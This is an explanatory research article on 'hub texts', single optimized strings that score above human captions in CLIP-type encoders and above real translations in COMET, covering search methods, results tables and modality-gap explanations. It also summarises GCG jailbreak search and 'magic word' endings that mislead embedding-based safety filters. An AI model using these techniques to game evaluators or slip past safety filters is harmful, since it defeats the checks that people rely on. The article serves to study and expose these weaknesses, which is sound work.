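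Sälzer and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP) when running time is measured against n itself. The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether tiles can fill a region under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. For any such puzzle, they show how to build an encoder that accepts a string exactly when it spells out a valid tiling. A fast way to find accepted strings would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly.

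The result doesn't directly apply to CLIP. The encoders in the proof use hardmax attention, in which each position takes information only from the positions with the highest attention score. CLIP uses softmax attention, which gives every position some weight, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their hardness results hold for softmax. Their theorem also covers a family of encoders, including some built to represent puzzles, while CLIP ViT-B/32 is one trained network with a fixed maximum text length. A result about the worst members of a family is weak evidence about any particular member.

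Finding the best string is plausibly NP-hard for CLIP-type encoders in general, but the number of possible strings doesn't prove it. A proof would also have limited relevance to an attacker, because it would concern finding the guaranteed best string in the worst case. An attacker needs only a string that scores higher than most captions, which Deguchi and colleagues found in an afternoon on eight GPUs.

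## Where did the method come from, and what are the alternatives?

Before working on CLIP, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai used an earlier version of their method to fool a metric that grades translations. Deguchi explained the method's origin in the June 2026 talk. As a doctoral student, Deguchi was building a vector database at Japan's National Institute of Informatics so that researchers could search a language model's training text. A few mysterious entries kept appearing near the top of the results, whatever the query. Deguchi never found a real fix and handled them case by case.

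Late in 2024, Deguchi saw an announcement for a contest at a workshop of NLP2025, a Japanese conference on language processing. Entrants had to fool the automatic metrics that grade translations and grammar corrections. ehiMetrick, a team from Ehime University, described the aim as making people wonder how such a method could earn a high score. Morioka, Sugiyama and colleagues (2025) describe two very simple tricks in *NLP2025SharedTask翻訳部門*, their slides from the translation track. They raised one metric's score by joining two sentences, and another's by adding a note that a professional had done the translation.

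Deguchi's idea was to make one of those troublesome database entries on purpose. If a single text could score highly against everything, a team could submit it as the translation of every sentence and still get a top score. The three researchers worked on this for about two months, up to the deadline, and won the Best Hacking Award.

### One string against COMET

Deguchi and colleagues targeted COMET, which scores a translation by passing its embedding through a further network, together with the embeddings of the source sentence and a human reference translation. Because that network is nonlinear, the average of the reference embeddings is no longer guaranteed to be the best vector. They started from that average and improved it with 10,000 steps of gradient descent, leaving COMET unchanged.

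For English to Japanese, they then trained an inversion model on a million Japanese sentences, generated 1,024 texts from the hub embedding and kept the one that scored best. The last step was a greedy local search, which went through the string from left to right, tried all 250,000 tokens in COMET's vocabulary at each position and kept the best one. The search repeated these passes until one changed nothing, which usually took fewer than ten passes. In total it covered 140 positions at 44 seconds each, or 1.7 hours on eight GPUs.

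Deguchi and colleagues tuned their strings on sentences from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation contest, and tested them on 997 sentences from the 2024 edition. They compared the strings with M2M100, a real translation model with 418 million parameters. The table also includes scores on chrF, an older metric that counts the short runs of characters a translation shares with the reference.

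| | English–Japanese COMET | English–Japanese chrF | English–German COMET | English–German chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Step 1: hub embedding | 91.1 | – | 97.1 | – |
| Step 2: decoded text | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Step 3: after greedy local search | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

The hub embedding scores extremely well, but turning it into text loses 30 points in Japanese and 51 in German. The local search recovers 18 points in Japanese and 21 in German. The resulting Japanese string is well ahead of M2M100, while the German one is ahead by only 1.8 points.

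The decoded Japanese text is a readable, if odd, sentence. The final string begins with the Czech word "podnikání" and continues in a mixture of Japanese, Burmese and Thai. The string gets a COMET score of 89.6 as a translation of "It's a year of transition for me." Its scores are also more consistent than M2M100's, with less than half the standard deviation. Its lowest score on the test sentences is 42.5, compared with 14.7 for M2M100.

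M2M100 is a fairly weak baseline, though. Deguchi and colleagues also placed the string on the English–Japanese leaderboard for 2023, where its score of 83.1 beat at least six real systems but was below the best score, 88.2. Even this comparison favours the string, because they had tuned it on the same sentences and references. The leaderboard still matters because the WMT organisers used COMET in 2024 to decide which systems human judges would evaluate, so a fake entry could have taken a real system's place.

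Deguchi and colleagues also tried the English–Japanese string on other language pairs without any further tuning, again using the 2023 sentences:

| | Hub text | M2M100 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese–English | 63.4 | 69.1 |
| English–German | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| German–English | 60.7 | 75.6 |

The string scores lower than M2M100 on all three language pairs, though they describe this as generalising across languages. Some of the effect carries over. On the same English–German sentences, a string tuned for Japanese scored about 15 points higher than the text decoded specifically for German, which scored 46.9.

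### Universal translations of BLEURT

Yan, Wang and colleagues had already found texts that a translation metric wrongly scores highly for almost any sentence (*BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, 2023). They were studying what happens when a translation model is trained to raise its score on a metric. For each source sentence, the model produced 12 candidate translations, the metric scored them, and training made the high-scoring candidates more probable. They did this with six metrics and six translation directions.

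Training an English–German model on BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a reference, raised its BLEURT score by 15% but made its translations useless. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the model produced the same German text 689 times and a near-copy another 386 times. The text praises a hotel's location and helpful staff. BLEURT gave it 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was "a". With BARTScore, another neural metric, a German–English model learned to repeat "Mallorca!"

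Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews. They suggest that BLEURT learned to give such sentences high scores because some of its training examples came from the same data. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, so they think it may give high scores to any text that is easy to generate.

COMET did not collapse in these experiments, and Yan and colleagues suggested that it might be more robust. The hub text later found for COMET doesn't directly contradict them, because they tested an older version. Their method was also less likely to find a hub text, so a metric can pass their test and still have one. Training a translation model finds only texts that the model can easily learn to write, whereas a search that tries every token at every position can find a mixture of Czech, Burmese and Thai.

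### Why the researchers moved to images

Reviewers rejected the COMET work twice in 2025. It appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics, as *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Text* by Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026). Deguchi recalls that one especially damaging objection was that the problem might not be very serious, because a translation and its reference are both texts and a simple string comparison would catch many hub texts.

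The chrF scores support the reviewer. M2M100 averages 21.4 in Japanese and the hub text 2.7, so anyone who looked at both metrics would notice something wrong. Deguchi and colleagues reply that people often use COMET alone, for example to filter training data, and that the need for a filter seems obvious only now that someone has found a hub text. They add that the decoded text from the second step is fluent and therefore harder to detect. But its chrF score is only 4.2, so comparing the two metrics would expose it too, and its COMET score of 61.3 is too low to be much use for cheating.

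The objection is much weaker for images, because a photograph has no characters to compare with a caption. Deguchi therefore moved the problem to CLIP and improved the method by replacing gradient descent in the first step with an exact average, and the greedy search in the last step with beam local search.

### Ranking tokens with a gradient

Both these local searches try every token in the vocabulary at each position. The main alternative, HotFlip, uses the encoder's gradient to estimate which tokens are worth trying.

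Inside a text encoder, each token starts out as a vector, its token embedding. Let e be the embedding of the current token at some position, and let g be the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding. The gradient shows how the score would change if e moved slightly in any direction. If e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, the change in the score is approximately

(e′ − e) · g

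One backward pass through the encoder gives g, and the dot product of g with each row of the vocabulary ranks all the replacements. Suppose g is (0.03, −0.01) and the current token's embedding is (1, 1). A replacement at (2, 0) has a predicted gain of 0.04, while one at (0, 1) has a predicted loss of 0.03, so the search would try the first.

The prediction is exact only for tiny movements, and a different token can be far from the current one. HotFlip therefore uses the ranking to shortlist tokens, then computes the real score for each. Universal triggers extend the technique by summing the gradients over many inputs to find one phrase that affects all of them.

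Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) was designed to find text that gets around a chatbot's safety training. It ranks replacements at every position at once, tests a random batch of the most promising ones, and keeps the best one. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) used batches of 512. Beam local search tries about 96 times as many replacements for each string on the beam in each round.

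### Searching for prompts with CLIP

Gradient-guided searches already exist for CLIP, but with a different purpose. Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, wanted text prompts that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture. Their method, PEZ, looks for a text P that minimises

1 − cos(f(P), g(x))

where f is CLIP's text encoder, g its image encoder and x the picture.

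PEZ keeps a list of vectors that needn't correspond to real tokens. In each step, it finds the nearest real token to each vector and computes the gradient for those tokens, but applies the gradient to the original vectors. Simpler methods replace the vectors with real tokens after every step. If a step is too small to reach a different token, the vector returns to where it was and the search makes no progress. In PEZ, small steps add up until a vector is closer to a new token.

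Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on 100 pictures from each of four collections, including MSCOCO. They generated new pictures from the prompts and measured their similarity to the originals with a larger CLIP model that was not used in the search. With prompts of eight tokens, the average similarity on MSCOCO was 0.674. A tool that combines a captioning model with a large bank of keywords reached 0.690, but used up to 77 tokens. Longer PEZ prompts didn't always generate better pictures, but they always had higher CLIP similarity to the target picture, which gives some support to the idea that a longer hub text might score higher.

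They also searched for one prompt to match several pictures in the same style. One result begins "npr anime novels" and is a jumble of words and fragments, much like a hub text. Matching these pictures is easier, however, because the prompt can describe their shared style, while a hub text must match thousands of images that have little in common except that they are photographs.

Replacing g(x) with the mean image vector would make PEZ search for a hub text, and each step would take no longer than it does for a single image. GCG could use the same substitution.

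### Do gradients help?

Williams and colleagues compared PEZ, GCG, random search and AutoDAN on pictures generated from 100 prompts. Random search tries a batch of random replacements and keeps the best, without using a gradient. AutoDAN adds one token at a time and can use a language model to favour readable text.

GCG and the readable version of AutoDAN reached the highest CLIP similarities, and PEZ scored slightly lower. GCG and random search both found good prompts within about 20 steps, then improved very slowly. They performed so similarly that Williams and colleagues ask why the gradient makes so little difference. If the same is true for hub texts, an attacker without gradients would do almost as well as one with them. Beam local search might also work nearly as well if it tried a few hundred random tokens in each round instead of the whole vocabulary.

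Every search in the comparison found prompts with a higher CLIP similarity to the picture than the prompt that had produced it. Captions from BLIP-2, a captioning model, had lower CLIP similarities but generated pictures closer to the originals than GCG's prompts did. So a search can raise the CLIP score without describing the picture better, even when it has only one picture to match.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports the opposite result for text search. It compares HotFlip with random replacement on three text retrieval models, using a collection of real questions. HotFlip reduced search accuracy more, with shortlists of the same size or smaller. The gradient may be a better guide in those models than in CLIP, but the two comparisons also differ in their goals and in the texts they optimise, so they don't show which approach would find the better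 hub text.

### Universal strings for text encoders

Of the related work, attacks on text search are closest in aim to the search for a hub text, since the attacker wants one planted passage to appear for many different queries. In GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's gradient-guided method, the average query has the same role as the hub embedding has for images.

These attacks have been slow. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) found that HotFlip spent most of its time adding up gradients for each pair of query and passage. They cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. When similarity is a cosine or an inner product, using the average query avoids handling the queries one by one. Li and colleagues also found that HotFlip performs poorly in a black-box setting.

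Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, looked for short endings that could be added to any text. They noticed that text embeddings crowd around a common direction, and searched for the ending w that maximises

Σ cos(e(s + w), e*)

Here s + w is a text with the ending attached, e(s + w) is its embedding, e* is the mean direction, and the sum runs over many texts. A successful ending makes any text look more similar to all others, which can mislead safety filters built on embeddings. They ran the search on several text embedding models with sentences from Wikipedia, and the best single tokens shifted similarities by up to several standard deviations. Their black-box search could find only single tokens, and longer endings required gradients.

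A magic word moves another text's embedding toward the centre of the text embeddings, whereas a hub text is used on its own and needs an embedding close to the centre of the image embeddings.

### Access, cost and readability

The methods in this table had different targets, so the costs give only a rough idea of which is cheaper.

| Method | Target | Access needed | Reported cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
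| COMET method, with greedy local search | All test sentences | Gradients of the scoring network | 1.7 hours on 8 GPUs for the local search | Nonsense in several scripts |
| CLIP method, with beam local search | 5,000 images | Embeddings | 3.5 hours on 8 GPUs for the local search | Mostly nonsense |
| Training on BLEURT | All training sentences | Scores | Training a translation model | Nearly fluent German |
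| HotFlip in text search | Many queries | Gradients | 15 minutes per passage | No reward for fluency |
| GCG | One image | Gradients | 512 candidates per step | Mostly nonsense |
| PEZ | One or a few images | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass per step | Words mixed with nonsense |
| AutoDAN with a language model | One image | Gradients and a language model | One new token per step | Readable phrases |

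Beam local search doesn't need gradients, but this advantage is limited because the method is practical mainly for people who have a copy of the encoder, and they can compute gradients too.

Readability could matter more to an attacker, because people can easily spot a nonsense string. AutoDAN shows that a search can produce readable text with a high CLIP similarity, at least for one image. Matching thousands of images may be harder with readable text, because grammar limits which words the search can choose.

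Deguchi and colleagues compare beam local search only with greedy local search and report no gradient-guided baseline for CLIP. Testing one would take relatively little compute. At the settings Williams and colleagues used, a full GCG run of 3,000 steps scores about 1.5 million strings, while beam local search with a beam of 5 scores an estimated 94 million. A combined method could use gradients to choose a few hundred tokens for each round of beam local search, and try the whole vocabulary only at the end to check that no single-token replacement improves the result.

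## How well does one string score on images it was not tuned on?

Deguchi and colleagues compared each encoder's string with human captions on photographs not used in the search. The string had the higher average score in all ten encoders on the MSCOCO test images, and in five of the ten on the less familiar nocaps images.

### The captioning experiment

Three of the encoders come from OpenAI, three from LAION (a nonprofit that releases open data sets and models) and three from Apple. The tenth, AltCLIP, is OpenAI's CLIP with a different text encoder. In names like ViT-L/14, the letter before the slash gives the size of the image network (B, L, H and g, from smallest to largest), and the number after it is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into. A second number, such as 336, is the width of the whole image in pixels.

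Each image had four competing texts: a human caption, a caption from the captioning model BLIP-2, and the strings from greedy and beam local search. This table compares the beam search strings with the human captions. Average scores are comparable only within a row.

| Encoder | MSCOCO: human | MSCOCO: hub text | MSCOCO: win rate | nocaps: human | nocaps: hub text | nocaps: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
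| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 78.6% | 0.758 | 0.814 | 71.1% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 54.7% | 0.623 | 0.622 | 49.5% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14-336 | 0.654 | 0.701 | 67.7% | 0.631 | 0.663 | 62.6% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 0.748 | 0.782 | 60.1% | 0.740 | 0.729 | 44.3% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.771 | 0.825 | 65.9% | 0.759 | 0.716 | 35.4% |
| LAION ViT-g/14 | 0.721 | 0.747 | 58.2% | 0.714 | 0.680 | 38.4% |
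| Apple DFN2B ViT-L/14 | 0.722 | 0.814 | 76.6% | 0.712 | 0.737 | 56.8% |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14 | 0.838 | 0.974 | 83.9% | 0.837 | 0.841 | 51.1% |
| Apple DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 | 0.837 | 1.023 | 90.0% | 0.841 | 0.814 | 41.1% |
| AltCLIP | 0.635 | 0.643 | 52.1% | 0.623 | 0.628 | 51.8% |

MSCOCO has five human captions per image and nocaps has ten. Deguchi and colleagues don't specify how they use these captions to calculate the win rate. A string that outscores one typical caption on 78.6% of images would outscore the highest-scoring of five less often.

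BLIP-2's captions are easier to beat than the human ones because their average score is lower in every encoder on both collections. The hub text beats BLIP-2's average in all ten encoders on MSCOCO. On nocaps it beats it in seven and ties in an eighth (0.814 each in Apple's ViT-H/14-378). This comparison is arguably more relevant to cheating in a captioning contest, because the rival entries would come from captioning models, not people.

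### Which differences are statistically reliable?

Deguchi and colleagues tested the difference between the two search methods for significance using paired bootstrap resampling. They drew 1,000 new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and compared the two strings' averages on each. Beam local search was significantly better (p < 0.05) in nine of the ten encoders on MSCOCO and in all ten on nocaps.

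They didn't report a significance test comparing the string with the human captions, but we can make a rough estimate. In ViT-B/32, the scores of the string and of the human captions both have a standard deviation of 0.08 on MSCOCO. If the two sets of scores are unrelated, the difference between their averages over 5,000 images has a standard error of about 0.0016. The smallest lead on MSCOCO, 0.008 in AltCLIP, would be about five standard errors if its scores have a similar spread, which is very unlikely to be chance. On nocaps, the difference of 0.001 in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 is best treated as a tie.

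Both calculations account only for chance in the choice of test images, not for chance in the search, which might find a better or worse string on a second run.

### How much of the effect is specific to MSCOCO?

The average win rate over the ten encoders is 68.8% on MSCOCO and 50.2% on nocaps. It falls because the strings score lower on nocaps rather than because the human captions score higher. The average human caption score differs by at most 0.023 between the two collections in any encoder, while the strings' scores drop by between 0.015 (AltCLIP) and 0.209 (Apple's ViT-H/14-378).

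A string can be overfitted to the particular 5,000 tuning images or to MSCOCO photographs in general. Overfitting to the particular images can't explain the MSCOCO results above, because none of the test images were used in the search. Its effect should also be small. The average of 5,000 scores with a standard deviation of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.0011. For the best of N strings, chance inflates the tuning average by at most roughly √(2 ln N) standard errors. Even if N is 10¹⁰⁸, the number of possible 23-token strings, that is only about 22 standard errors, or 0.025. Adding more MSCOCO photographs to the search would therefore help little, but adding other kinds of photographs might help a lot.

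So the fall on nocaps is mostly due to the different kind of image. Agrawal and colleagues chose the nocaps images to be varied and crowded. None of them shows only one kind of object, while 20% of MSCOCO images do. Almost 22% show more than six kinds, compared with less than 10% in MSCOCO. But the two collections overlap a good deal. In the larger nocaps test split, which was selected in the same way, 82% of the images contain at least one kind of object familiar from MSCOCO.

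Agrawal and colleagues divide nocaps into images with only familiar objects, only new ones, or both. Deguchi and colleagues report a single win rate for the whole collection, so we can't tell whether the strings do worse because the objects are new or because the scenes are more crowded. Separate win rates for the three groups would help answer this.

On images the string was not tuned on, the win rate falls by 0.3 to 7.5 percentage points in OpenAI's three encoders and AltCLIP, and by 15.8 to 48.9 points in the six from LAION and Apple. Size can't fully explain the difference, because the win rate falls by 5.2 points in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and by 15.8 in LAION's. The training data may matter, but with one string per encoder this is only a guess.

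How much of the effect generalizes also depends on the baseline. For the average encoder, the advantage over human captions disappears on nocaps. But the string, unlike a human caption, doesn't describe the image, so a fairer baseline might be a caption paired with a random image, which has a CLIPScore of about 0.38 on MSCOCO (a cosine of about 0.15). Against that baseline, the ViT-B/32 string keeps nearly all of its effect, scoring 0.842 on MSCOCO and 0.814 on nocaps. Even at the lowest win rate in the table, 35.4%, a meaningless string outscored a human description on about 1,600 photographs.

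### The encoder that agrees best with people

Apple's DFN5B ViT-H/14-378 has both the highest win rate on MSCOCO and the largest fall on nocaps. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (Gomes, Zerva and Martins, 2025) compared CLIPScore with four sets of human caption ratings, and of the ten encoders, this one had the highest correlation on all four. On the expert ratings of Flickr captions, its rank correlation was 56.6, compared with 51.5 for ViT-B/32.

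In this encoder, the nonsense string scores higher than the human caption nine times out of ten on MSCOCO, but only 41.1% of the time on nocaps. The rate for the string from greedy local search falls similarly, from 87.3% to 37.5%. Since two searches produced almost the same fall, the cause is probably something about the encoder and the images, not a quirk of one string.

One possible cause is the way Apple selected its training data. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, trained a small CLIP model to pick out good image-text pairs from a pool of billions. They fine-tuned this filter on three collections, including the MSCOCO training set. The filter may have favoured pairs that resemble MSCOCO, and encoders trained on those pairs could respond unusually to such images. Apple's three encoders do have three of the four highest win rates on MSCOCO.

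There is some evidence against this idea. Human captions score no higher on MSCOCO than on nocaps in this encoder (0.837 and 0.841), so the encoder doesn't seem to favour MSCOCO pairs in general. LAION's ViT-H/14, which was made without Apple's filter, also loses 30.5 points on nocaps. A direct test would be to tune a string on nocaps images and see whether the pattern reverses.

Deguchi and colleagues conclude from this encoder that hub texts exist regardless of how well a model performs. The results support that, since better agreement with people clearly gave no protection on MSCOCO. They don't show that better encoders are more vulnerable. Across the ten encoders, the rank correlation between agreement with the expert ratings and win rate is about 0.46 on MSCOCO but −0.50 on nocaps, and with so few encoders, either figure could easily be chance.

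### Scores on single images

Deguchi and colleagues also report how the scores vary from image to image, for ViT-B/32 on MSCOCO:

| Text | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| Human captions | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 1.08 |
| Greedy search string | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Beam search string | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.05 |

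The beam search string's scores vary across images about as much as those of the human captions. Its lowest score is slightly below the lowest human caption score, and a human caption has the highest score overall.

The examples that Deguchi and colleagues print are unusually favourable to the string. Its scores on the skateboard, cat and kitchen photographs are all between 1.7 and 2.4 standard deviations above its mean. On a typical image, its lead over the human caption is closer to 0.08 than to the roughly 0.2 in those examples.

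The string's score on an image also seems largely unrelated to the human caption's score on that image. If the two were unrelated and both followed a bell curve with these means and spreads, the string would outscore the caption on about 77% of images, and it actually does so on 78.6%. For the greedy search string, the same calculation gives 40%, and the actual figure is 39.1%.

### A weak search can make an encoder look safe

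The win rate for AltCLIP on MSCOCO was 12.9% with greedy local search and 52.1% with beam local search. The encoder was the same in both cases, so anyone who had tried only greedy search, the older method, would have badly underestimated the problem.

Every figure in the main table is likewise a lower bound on what the best possible string could do. A low win rate may mean that the encoder is hard to fool or that the search did poorly, so the table is not a ranking of the encoders by robustness. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, for example, has one of the lower win rates, but that may be because its five-word string is too short.

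A better search also improves results on new kinds of image. Beam local search raised the average win rate across the ten encoders from 53.1% to 68.8% on MSCOCO and from 32.0% to 50.2% on nocaps. None of the greedy search strings reached the human average on nocaps.

LAION's ViT-g/14 is the exception, as its greedy search string has a higher win rate on MSCOCO (63.4%) than its beam search string (58.2%). On nocaps, the beam search string has the higher win rate, 38.4% against 35.2%. The greedy string seems to have been more narrowly suited to MSCOCO photographs.

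### SigLIP 2

All ten encoders were trained with a loss that compares each true image-text pair with the other pairs in its batch. Google's SigLIP 2 instead uses a loss that treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the two belong together. Deguchi and colleagues repeated the search on the base version of SigLIP 2, which takes images 256 pixels wide.

| Text | MSCOCO | nocaps |
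|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions | 0.354 | 0.352 |
| Human captions | 0.381 | 0.380 |
| Greedy search string | 0.356 | 0.335 |
| Beam search string | 0.406 | 0.400 |

SigLIP 2 gives much lower scores than the other encoders, but the beam search string again beats the human average on both collections. It keeps most of its lead on nocaps (0.020, compared with 0.025 on MSCOCO). This makes it unlikely that hub texts depend on the batch comparison in CLIP's loss. The lead is small, about 0.01 in cosine, and Deguchi and colleagues give no win rates for SigLIP 2, so we don't know on how many images the string scored higher.

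### Would one string work in several encoders?

Deguchi and colleagues report each string's scores only in the encoder they tuned it for. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a service uses would need a string that works in several. A basic test would be to score each of the ten existing strings in all ten encoders, which would take little compute because it needs no new search.

We might expect a little transfer because several of the strings contain "photo", "photographer" or "camera". LAION also used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to decide which image-text pairs to keep in its training data, as Fang and colleagues describe, so a string that exploits ViT-B/32 might have some effect in LAION's encoders too.

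In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white image, changed random pixel values one at a time, and kept each change that brought the image closer to a chosen text. After 50,000 attempts per text, they had altered only about 0.3% of the values. In CLIP ViT-B/16, 94.1% of the resulting images were closer to their chosen text than to any of 999 others. The procedure worked on several encoders, but the images were specific to the encoder they were made with.

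In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found a single pattern of small pixel changes that misleads many CLIP encoders when added to an image. They optimised the pattern against a collection of encoders instead of one. They compared collections of 16, 32 and 64 encoders, and transfer improved as the collection grew.

Beam local search could use the same idea. Let Jₑ(w) be the average score of string w in encoder e, and hₑ the average score of human captions there. A search over E encoders could maximise

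(1/E) Σₑ Jₑ(w) / hₑ

where dividing by hₑ stops the encoders with the highest scores from dominating. Each candidate would need embedding E times, so three encoders of similar size would take about three times as long as one. The resulting string would probably score lower in each encoder than a string made for that encoder alone, but nobody knows by how much.

### Medical images and newer embedding models

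MSCOCO and nocaps both consist of photographs of ordinary scenes, so results on them don't measure how a string tuned on such photographs would score on X-rays, satellite images, diagrams or scanned documents. These might be far from the average MSCOCO photograph in embedding space, in which case the string would probably do worse. But an attacker who knew that a database held X-rays could tune a string on X-rays.

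Specialised encoders have the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues also attacked BiomedCLIP, an encoder for medical images and text, by making nearly blank images that matched written X-ray reports. These images had an average cosine of 0.51 with the reports, compared with 0.41 for the real X-rays. But they made each image to match only one report, so the result doesn't show that a single text could match many X-rays.

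Embedding models built from large multimodal language models are also untested. *Generative Giants, Retrieval Weaklings* (2025) reports that such models produce less distinctive embeddings, with different inputs concentrated around similar features. If their image embeddings have a higher average cosine with one another, the best possible hub embedding also has a higher average score, by the square-root rule. The models wouldn't necessarily be more vulnerable, because human captions might score higher too, and a search might not find any text close to the hub embedding.

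## Why do these strings score so highly?

Deguchi and colleagues suggest two reasons. During the search, the string's embedding moved away from those of ordinary texts and towards those of images. The string also contains words that are probably common in CLIP's training captions. Research on word order has found that swapping words in a caption often has little effect on its similarity to an image, which may explain why the strings can be so ungrammatical.

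### The gap between images and texts

CLIP's image and text embeddings form two separate clusters, even though training pulls matching pairs together. This separation is called the modality gap, and it is commonly measured as the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. *Mind the Gap*, the 2022 paper that first described it, reports a distance of 0.82 for MSCOCO. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports distances from 0.52 to 1.08 for six encoders, the largest being for SigLIP 2. It also reports that bringing the two means together leaves the clusters almost as distinct as before.

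Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the mean image and text embeddings in the CLIP and SigLIP encoders they tested. They could tell image embeddings from text embeddings without error using only their positions along this direction.

Images vary little in their position along the gap. Sawai and Zhou found in *GapAttack* (2026), a study of altered images, that the standard deviation of these positions in ViT-B/32 is only 5.3% of the distance between the means. Moving a text towards the images along this direction therefore raises its similarity with all of them by almost the same amount.

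Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* proposed that the two networks place their embeddings in different narrow cones even before training, and that the contrastive loss preserves the separation. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) accepts that the gap exists before training but attributes it mainly to the loss. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that neither the width of the cones nor the temperature in the loss affects the final gap, and attributes it to embeddings that use only some of the available dimensions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) instead derives the gap from low temperatures.

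Another proposed explanation for the gap is that images contain more information than their captions. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) examines a small example in which two images share one caption. The loss pulls all three embeddings together, so in this simple case a difference in information isn't enough to create a gap.

### The path of the search

Deguchi and colleagues plotted the path of the search on ViT-B/32 in three dimensions, along with the images, the captions and the hub embedding. They reduced the embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. During the search, the string's embedding left the text cluster and moved towards the centre of the image cluster. The string's average score rose steeply at first and then levelled off. They describe the final string as behaving more like an image than a text in the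 embedding space.

The string moved towards the centre, as expected, because this raises the average score. It also left the text cluster, which is more informative. CLIP's text encoder can evidently place a text outside the region that captions occupy, at least in this three-dimensional view of one search. The final string was still far from the hub embedding.

### How a correct match can lose

Measurements in ImageBind by Zhang and colleagues show how a correct match can lose to a central point. In their main test, the queries are captions and the hub is an altered image:

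| Pair | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| A random image and a text | 0.014 |
| An image and its own caption | 0.311 |
| The altered image and a text query | 0.392 |
| The centre of the text queries and a text query | 0.454 |

A caption is much closer to its own image than to a random one, and contrastive training requires nothing more. But the average similarity between a caption and its own image is 0.311, which leaves plenty of room for higher scores. The altered image has a higher average similarity to the captions, although it has no particular connection with any of them. A correct image can still score higher than the altered one if it fits its caption unusually well, or if the caption is far from the centre of the queries.

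A hub has less of an advantage when the queries and the indexed items are the same kind of input. In ImageBind, two random texts have an average cosine similarity of 0.219, and two random images 0.292, so ordinary items already score fairly high. Zhang and colleagues think this is why their altered images ranked first for only 5.5% of image queries, compared with 85.1% of text queries. But the image queries were all photographs of birds, while the text queries were MSCOCO captions, which may explain part of the difference.

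### How much does the gap cost a caption in CLIP?

Sharma and Saxena split each similarity score into two parts. Let β be an embedding's position along the gap direction, measured from the origin, and let ⊥ mark the rest of the embedding. The cosine of image x and text t, both of length 1, is then

cos(x, t) = x⊥ · t⊥ + βₓβₜ

Based on the averages in *Mind the Gap*, the mean image lies at about 0.39 along this direction and the mean caption at about −0.43. The product is about −0.17, so the gap lowers the cosine between a typical image and a typical caption by about 0.17, whether or not they match.

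Describing an image correctly raises a caption's score by slightly less than the gap penalty lowers it. In ViT-B/32, a human caption has an average cosine of about 0.30 with its own image and 0.15 with a random one, a difference of 0.15. A string that avoided the gap penalty could therefore score about as well as a correct caption without describing any particular image.

The ViT-B/32 hub text has an average cosine of 0.337 with the images, which is 0.18 more than a caption has with a random image. That difference is close to the estimated penalty, but no one has reported the string's position along the gap direction, so we don't know how much of its score comes from avoiding the penalty.

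### Would closing the gap remove hubs?

If hub texts benefit from the gap, closing it should make them weaker. Suppose we shift all the image embeddings and all the text embeddings towards each other until their means meet, then scale every vector back to length 1. The same averages give these rough estimates for the cosine with an image:

| | Original CLIP | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated caption | 0.15 | 0.39 |
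| Correct caption | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Best possible vector, averaged over all images | 0.69 | 0.61 |

After the shift, the best possible vector scores less than 0.05 above a correct caption, compared with almost 0.4 before. The ViT-B/32 string reached only about half of the original maximum, so a string of similar quality would probably score below most correct captions after the shift. No one seems to have tried the search on shifted embeddings.

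However, the shift can create hubs among ordinary texts, such as the class names in the classification tests by Sato and colleagues, who cite the hub text work. Let g be the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. They subtracted αg from every image and added αg to every class name, so that the means meet at α = 0.5. Before the vectors are scaled back to length 1, the score of image x with class name t becomes

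x · t + α(x · g) − α(g · t) − α²‖g‖²

For a given image, only the first and third terms differ between class names. The third term adds an amount that depends only on the class name and is largest for the names furthest from the images along the gap. Suppose −(g · t) is 0.40 for "tulip" and 0.30 for "rose". At α = 0.5, "tulip" gains 0.20 and "rose" gains 0.15, so an image that originally scored higher for "rose" by less than 0.05 now gets the label "tulip".

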